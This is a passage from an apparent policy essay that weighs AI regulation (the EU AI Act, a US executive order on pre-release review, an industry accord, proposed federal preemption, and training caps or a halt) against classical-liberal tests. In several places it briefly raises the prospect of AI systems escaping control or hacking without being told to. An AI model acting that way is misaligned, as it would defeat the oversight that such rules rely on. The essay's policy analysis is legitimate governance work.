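The EU's AI Act gives officials far more power than any of the American laws. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models, and restrict or recall them. It can also fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could owe €600 million, which is much harder to treat as a business expense than California's $1 million.

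The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, poses such a risk. The Commission can also designate a smaller model based on factors such as its abilities and number of users, so a developer can't be sure in advance which rules will apply.

Systemic risk also covers more than Mill would allow. It includes threats to public health and security, but also serious negative effects on fundamental rights or on society as a whole. An official could cite effects on society to act against a chatbot whose users adopted unpopular opinions. A classical liberal could keep the Commission's powers over weapons and loss of control but remove the rest.

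The power to recall a model could stop criminals from misusing one that its developer still hosts. It is of little use once people have downloaded copies, or if a system escapes from an American laboratory before its developer has offered it to anyone in Europe.

### Voluntary rules in Washington

In June 2026 President Trump signed an order inviting developers to give the government access to powerful models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. CBS News' *Trump signs AI executive order to give government early look* reports that the order expressly rules out mandatory licensing. It is therefore less restrictive than an approval system, but it does badly on the tests of advance knowledge and discretion, because a classified benchmark determines which models it covers and officials help choose the companies that get early access. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive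 Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026) finds no criteria for that choice.

Cato's Juan Londono warned that this could "open the door to potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The Department of War's treatment of Anthropic makes the warning credible and raises the question of how freely a company could decline. In August, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan 2026) reported that smaller laboratories were unhappy with the secrecy. The government has good reason to hide test questions that might help attackers, but much less reason to hide the procedure that companies must follow.

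The benchmark measures cyber abilities, so it may miss a model that is good only at biology. Review before release also comes too late to prevent accidents during training and internal testing. The order is therefore better suited to preventing misuse than to preventing loss of control.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the heads of six companies signed on 29 September, covers training as well as deployment. Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI agreed to monitor their models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking. Each also promised an internal team to check these controls, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord names no common auditor or testing method.

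On 3 December the companies agreed to hire their outside auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). If they do, their audits could begin a year before Illinois requires any. This supports Londono's view that self-regulation can achieve something. But a company can abandon the accord when a rival overtakes it, and companies that never signed have made no such commitment. The accord itself includes the statement that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

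The Justice Department took the older liberal approach of prosecuting wrongdoers. In November it announced a task force to coordinate cases against foreign states, criminal organisations and others who misuse AI. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) says the task force's practical effect remains to be seen. Of all these measures, prosecution restricts lawful users the least, but it can't deter an AI system.

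### One federal rule or fifty state rules

Congress had still passed no comprehensive AI law when Keith (2026) described the debate on 2 December in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. The main dispute was over whether federal law should override, or pre-empt, state law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. He also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some broadband money, though a state can't easily tell in advance what an official will find onerous.

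Free-market writers have mostly wanted Congress to settle the matter. Cato's Jennifer Huddleston fears that a patchwork of state laws could disrupt innovation, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026). Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute says the authority to pre-empt state laws ultimately lies with Congress. Huddleston's worry is reasonable for AI laws in general but less so for the frontier laws, whose main burdens don't fall on small companies. A large developer can usually comply with all three states' laws by meeting the strictest requirement, such as the 72-hour deadline.

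The leading federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July. It would require developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to publish safety plans, report incidents and submit to independent review. The original bill would have stopped states from adding duties in those areas. In November Trahan proposed allowing stricter state laws to remain in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). This would protect states' freedom to experiment, but developers would not get the single set of rules they wanted.

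The audit and transparency rules in an earlier draft by the same two legislators would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them, which should appeal to readers of Higgs. The draft also allowed fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, or up to $365 million for a violation that lasted a year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

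That draft gave oversight to a Commerce Department centre for AI standards. In November PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that staff at the department's AI safety centre were informally answering to a White House office. A statute could limit this by specifying who appoints the centre's head and letting companies appeal to a court.

### What a cap or a halt would have to show

A cap on training would prohibit training above the threshold that now triggers disclosure. Companies would know the limit in advance, and officials would have little to decide at first. Supporters of a cap would have to show that danger rises steeply near it, and that audits and secure testing could not reduce that danger enough.

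They would also have to explain who changes the cap. If better algorithms halved the computation needed for a given ability every year, then after three years a company could use 10^26 operations to train a system that once needed 8 × 10^26. The legislature would have to keep lowering the cap or let an agency do it, and the agency would then have the discretion that the cap was meant to avoid.

A cap on model size is hard to justify by the risk of misuse alone, because a developer can often restrict customers' access to the dangerous ability instead, and a small specialised model might be dangerous while staying under the cap. The case for a cap is stronger if large systems might escape control, because restricting customers' access would not prevent that.

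An international halt, such as Yudkowsky's moratorium, has to meet a much higher standard. Its supporters must show that extinction is likely enough to outweigh the benefits lost, that no cap or containment rule would be enough, and that enough governments would comply. They must also show that the body enforcing the halt would not create a comparable danger of tyranny. The moratorium's limits on chips could be written as fairly clear rules, but its ban on dangerous research could not.

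### The measures compared

The verdicts separate misuse from extinction where the answer differs. SB 813 and AB 1405 appear as introduced.

| Measure | General and known in advance? | Aimed at harm to others? | Least restrictive that works? | Little discretion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Yes: measurable thresholds | Mostly: CalCompute is unrelated | Misuse: partly, through cheap disclosure. Extinction: no, developers set their own standard | Yes: nobody approves plans or models |
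| SB 813 and AB 1405 | Partly: certifiers' standards could differ | Depends on those standards | Misuse: yes, if certifiers are strict. Extinction: doubtful, since joining is optional | Partly: the attorney general chooses certifiers |
| New York RAISE Act | Yes: published duties | Yes: severe harm | Misuse: partly, through fast reports. Extinction: no, a report may come too late | Mostly: but only officials can enforce it |
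| Illinois SB 315 | Yes: published duties | Yes: catastrophic risk | Misuse: probably, since audits check promises. Extinction: no, auditors set no limit on risk | Mostly: but only the attorney general can enforce it |
| EU powers | Partly: officials can designate smaller models | Partly: "society as a whole" is too broad | Misuse: yes for hosted models. Extinction: doubtful, recall may come too late | No: officials can restrict or recall models |
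| June 2026 review order | No: the benchmark is secret | Yes: cyberattacks | Misuse: partly, for cyber only. Extinction: no, it misses training | No: no criteria for choosing partners |
| White House accord | Partly: companies choose their own controls | Yes: weapons and hacking | Misuse: perhaps, without compulsion. Extinction: no, companies can leave | Yes: it gives officials no new powers |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Yes: a computation threshold | Yes: severe risks | Misuse: probably, through outside review. Extinction: doubtful, developers write the plans | Partly: depends on who oversees the reviewers |
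| Training cap (proposed) | Yes: one number | Only if danger follows computation | Misuse: no, narrower locks exist. Extinction: yes, if danger rises steeply at the cap | At first: less once an agency revises it |
| International halt (proposed) | Chips: yes. Research: no | Yes, if the chance of extinction is serious | Misuse: no, narrower measures exist. Extinction: only if the odds are high and governments comply | No: officials must judge research |

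A libertarian who permits force only against an actual or imminent attack would reject every compulsory measure in the table, however well drafted. He could accept the accord if companies were free to refuse it, and he could support prosecuting people who use AI to attack others. Nozick's principle is less strict and would allow a compulsory safety test for a sufficiently dangerous training run.
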